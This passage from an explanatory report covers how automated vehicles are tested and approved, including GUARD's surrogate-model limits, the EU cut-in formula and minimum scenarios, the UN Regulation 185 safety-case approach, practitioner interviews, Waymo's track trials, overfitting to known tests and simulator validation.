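GUARD's probabilities are correct only if the safety margin varies as its model assumes. Tu and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a Gaussian process needs results that change smoothly enough. When they changed the rule for combining similarity across the five parameters from a product to a sum, the share of marked passes that really fail rose from 5.9% to 21.0%. At the priority road, a model fitted to the four passed tests would probably predict a margin of about 8 metres at a distance of 57 metres, where the car actually collides. GUARD's selection rule would then give little reason to run a test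 at that distance.

The regions also apply to only one version of the software. When Tu and colleagues made their planner more aggressive and ran GUARD again, the pass region shrank from 69.8% to 66.9% of the space and the fail region grew from 18.5% to 24.0%. Comparing the two maps is useful for finding what an update has made worse, such as a lane change beside merging traffic that the old version passed and the new one ended in a collision.

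Few-shot testing involves a similar trade-off. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* proposes adding noise to the surrogate models so that the error bound covers more vehicles, but this loosens the bound.

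## What regulators and developers accept as enough testing

Passing a finite set of tests does not prove that an automated vehicle is safe in untested scenarios, but authorities still have to decide which vehicles may go on sale. The European Union and the United Nations both let the manufacturer argue, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe throughout its operational design domain. The authority then checks part of that argument with its own tests.

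### The European Union's minimum set

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. An annex lists a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turns, emergency manoeuvres, motorway entries and exits, and toll stations. Manufacturers use the ones that can occur in the vehicle's operational design domain.

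For a cut-in, the regulation sets a limit that applies to every combination of gap and closing speed. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane, is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the hardest braking the formula assumes, ρ the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles β is 6 metres per second squared and τ is 0.3 seconds. If passengers stand or wear no seat belts, hard braking could injure them, so β is only 2.4 and τ is 0.12 seconds. Multiplying the result by the closing speed gives the gap above which the vehicle must avoid a collision:

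| Closing speed | Most vehicles | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.0 m | 7.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 13.1 m | 27.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 27.3 m | 60.5 m |

Most vehicles must avoid a collision in about 89% of cut-ins with gaps from 5 to 90 metres and closing speeds up to 20 metres per second, if every combination of gap and closing speed counts equally. This requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

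The limit covers infinitely many concrete scenarios, and an authority can test only a few. The system in the earlier example takes three seconds to recognise a car cutting in. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second the limit is a gap of 3.3 metres, so the system breaks the rule when it crashes at 12 and 16 metres. An authority that tested only gaps of 20, 28 and 40 metres would miss these failures.

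The authority chooses the combinations of test parameters, such as speed, lane curvature and type of target. Its cut-in tests must include avoidable and unavoidable cases, other vehicles that brake or accelerate, and different sideways speeds. The regulation requires "sufficient test coverage" but gives no figure for it, and does not specify how many values to try or which to combine. Simulation can supply part of the evidence, but the authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

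Manufacturers have to generate further scenarios from expert analysis or recorded data to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations". They must document their method, and their parameter ranges should not be limited to values already found in databases. They must also satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under control in untested conditions. The regulation does not describe the resulting list as complete. Manufacturers remain responsible for safety after approval and must report safety-relevant incidents.

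A footnote in the regulation suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. To show that it meets this target by driving alone, a fleet averaging 25 miles per hour would need to drive about 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times the distance Waymo reports. The regulation also requires assessors to be competent in ISO/PAS 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the system, but it does not take its scenarios from that standard.

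*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for cars that park themselves, so that manufacturers can sell them in unlimited numbers. Until then, an exemption scheme had capped each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 registrations a year. Self-parking cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision in their direction of travel, without the exceptions that apply to cut-ins on the road. The manufacturer selects the relevant tests from a list, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios.

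In one test, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If the manufacturer specifies a child one metre tall, the test does not show whether the car would stop for a smaller child.

### The United Nations rules

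In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared validation method. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 agreement does not provide for this, and its members include the United States, Canada and China, which are not in the 1958 agreement.

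The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force as of December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July. It counts as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months of the notice. Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, explains that the draft sets no single performance threshold. Manufacturers instead submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, adds that they must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and that monitoring continues after sale. The manufacturer thus chooses most of the scenarios, and the authority runs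 confirmatory tests.

Two proposals from April 2026, before the vote, cover how an assessor should choose those tests. The European Commission's explanatory text, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, bases the choice on the vehicle's functions, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests may lie inside that domain, at its edge or outside it. An assessor who works mainly from the safety case is likely to miss the scenarios it omits, such as one with a trailer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering body SAE proposed letting assessors point out missing scenarios, request evidence on them and vary the manufacturer's tests. This would help with the missing trailer scenario if the assessor thought of it.

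Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* argues that the regulation makes scenario coverage, with documented metrics and targets, a condition of approval, and that miles driven are not evidence. Foretellix has a commercial interest in coverage testing, and the regulation also requires real-world testing, which suggests that road driving still counts as some evidence. Even a mandatory coverage target would apply only to the scenario space the manufacturer declared.

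### How practitioners decide when to stop

*In the Driver's Seat* reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. They had no established way to tell when scenario coverage was sufficient, so they judged it by combining requirements, performance measures and experience. Two said that time and resources also influence how much they test.

One participant described releases in stages, each with a mileage target. Some also looked for saturation, where the system keeps behaving as expected as mileage increases. A rare situation may still not have come up by then, which is also the weakness of waiting for new clusters to stop appearing. Another participant treated certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as the higher standard. Seven of the nine participants were contacts of the research team or of its earlier industry partners, and nobody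 inspected the companies' test records. The study therefore shows that these practices exist but not how common they are.

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) looked for published methods that could help one carmaker. Four of its practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing, and five rated them for importance and urgency on a five-point scale. The two top-rated questions, tied at 4.40, were how testing should change for end-to-end systems and how to argue that their testing is complete.

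The researchers screened 1,389 papers and presented the 17 they kept to 21 practitioners. Sixteen of the papers were about generating critical scenarios and only one was about completeness, partly because the search excluded work not aimed at end-to-end systems, such as general stopping rules for recording traffic.

The method in the one study on completeness starts from driving skills such as changing lanes. It finds recorded examples of each skill, learns how their parameters vary together and generates plausible variations. Song and colleagues note that this makes coverage more systematic but does not ensure completeness. The practitioners found the approach highly relevant, but thought it was still unclear how to define a coverage target and work out what coverage is achievable. They were also interested in methods that search for dangerous scenarios, though many of the carmaker's own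 scenarios were recordings that its tools could not freely alter.

### Waymo's choice of hard tests

*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes how the company chose tests for a trial of published track protocols. The team started from the procedures that Euro NCAP and the US road safety agency use for driver assistance. They gave priority to hazards that Waymo's cars meet often, then picked the tests they expected to be hardest, as far as the track's equipment allowed. This left nine scenarios, four with pedestrians or cyclists and five with other cars.

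Waymo ran an easier pedestrian test once and set it aside. It also gave low priority to night tests after a few showed no difference from daylight. This saves track time but relies on monotonicity, the assumption that a vehicle that passes a harder test will also pass an easier one. Five of the eight open autopilots violated that assumption. Waymo describes scenario-based testing as one of several methods it uses.

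Most of the tests did not work as designed. In one, a child walks out from behind two parked cars, but Waymo's car detected the child before the parked cars hid it and slowed early. The testers added two more vehicles and blocked the view underneath them. They also deleted a side road from the car's map, because the car was slowing for the junction. In a cut-in test, they reduced the distance from 7.5 metres to 3. The car avoided contact in every run, including the harder ones.

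Schnelle and colleagues conclude that tests designed for driver assistance cannot be applied unchanged to a driverless car. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion, but the early braking supports it. When a car brakes early enough to avoid the intended emergency, it shows good anticipation, but the test does not measure its emergency braking.

### Tests that the developer knows in advance

Published protocols also let a developer tune its system to the exact test runs. If the official test consists of 20 fixed cut-ins and the developer repairs every failure among them, the system passes even if it still fails in 5% of all other cut-ins. Twenty new cut-ins drawn at random would include at least one failure 64% of the time, and 59 would do so 95% of the time.

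Allowing retries makes a system more likely to pass by chance, even if each attempt uses new tests. Two practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* said that failed certification tests may have to be repeated or rescheduled. If a system that fails 5% of cut-ins gets three attempts, each with 20 new random cut-ins, it has a 74% chance of passing all 20 in at least one attempt without any improvement. An authority that allows retries therefore has to require more tests each time or count the earlier failures.

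The EU guards against developers tuning vehicles to the tests mainly by having the authority pick the parameter values and letting it add scenarios. A requirement written as a formula is also harder to tune for than a list of points, because the developer has to satisfy it everywhere the formula applies. Waymo's trial gives some evidence that changing a known test is a useful check. The car also passed harder versions of the published tests, which is unlikely if it had only learned the published ones, although Waymo chose the changes itself.

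Changing the tests makes results harder to compare, and one interviewed practitioner already complained that developers rarely publish comparable results. An authority could publish the scenario types and parameter ranges but draw the exact values only on the day of the test. It would need new values for each software version, because the EU requires a record of the old ones. Drawing values this way would protect against tuning within the listed types, but a developer could still neglect situations that no list contains.

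### Whether simulated results count

A simulated pass counts as evidence only if the simulator predicts what the real car would do. Suppose a car closes on another at 20 metres per second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to avoid contact, and at 7.2 it needs 27.8. If the simulator uses 8 and the real brakes deliver 7.2, a simulated stop with 2 metres to spare would be a collision on the road.

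Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must document the data and scenarios they used to validate the simulator, state its limits and justify the difference they tolerate between simulated and real results. The assessment of the simulator determines what the authority lets them use it for. The validation scenarios must be sufficient to ensure that the simulator works equally well in other scenarios. Manufacturers therefore have to select a finite set of scenarios for validating the simulator too, and argue that the results hold beyond that set.

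A tester can check a simulator's accuracy by drawing 59 simulated cut-ins at random and repeating them on a track. If the simulator overstates the safety margin by more than 0.5 metres in none of them, the tester can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 5% of cut-ins of that kind. The tester can then accept only simulated passes with more than 0.5 metres to spare. The result does not apply to pedestrians or heavy rain, and the most dangerous cut-ins may be impossible to repeat safely on a track.

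Simulating perception is harder than simulating braking. The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* said that simulators reproduce effects such as reflections, materials and lighting poorly, and that a simulator good enough for testing planning might be unsuitable for testing perception. Those who worked with Song and colleagues had seen a similar problem in practice, when the system partly or entirely missed a pedestrian whose clothing blended into the background. In Waymo's trial, the sensors detected a hidden cyclist through the space beneath the parked vehicles. A simulator that modelled those vehicles as solid down to the ground would have hidden the cyclist and produced a different test.

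The software can also differ between simulation and the road. One interviewed practitioner reported that neural networks may behave differently after engineers compress and convert them for the car's computer. Companies therefore repeat the simulations after conversion, and many also run tests with the car's computer connected to the simulator, which can reveal delays that a software-only simulation leaves out.
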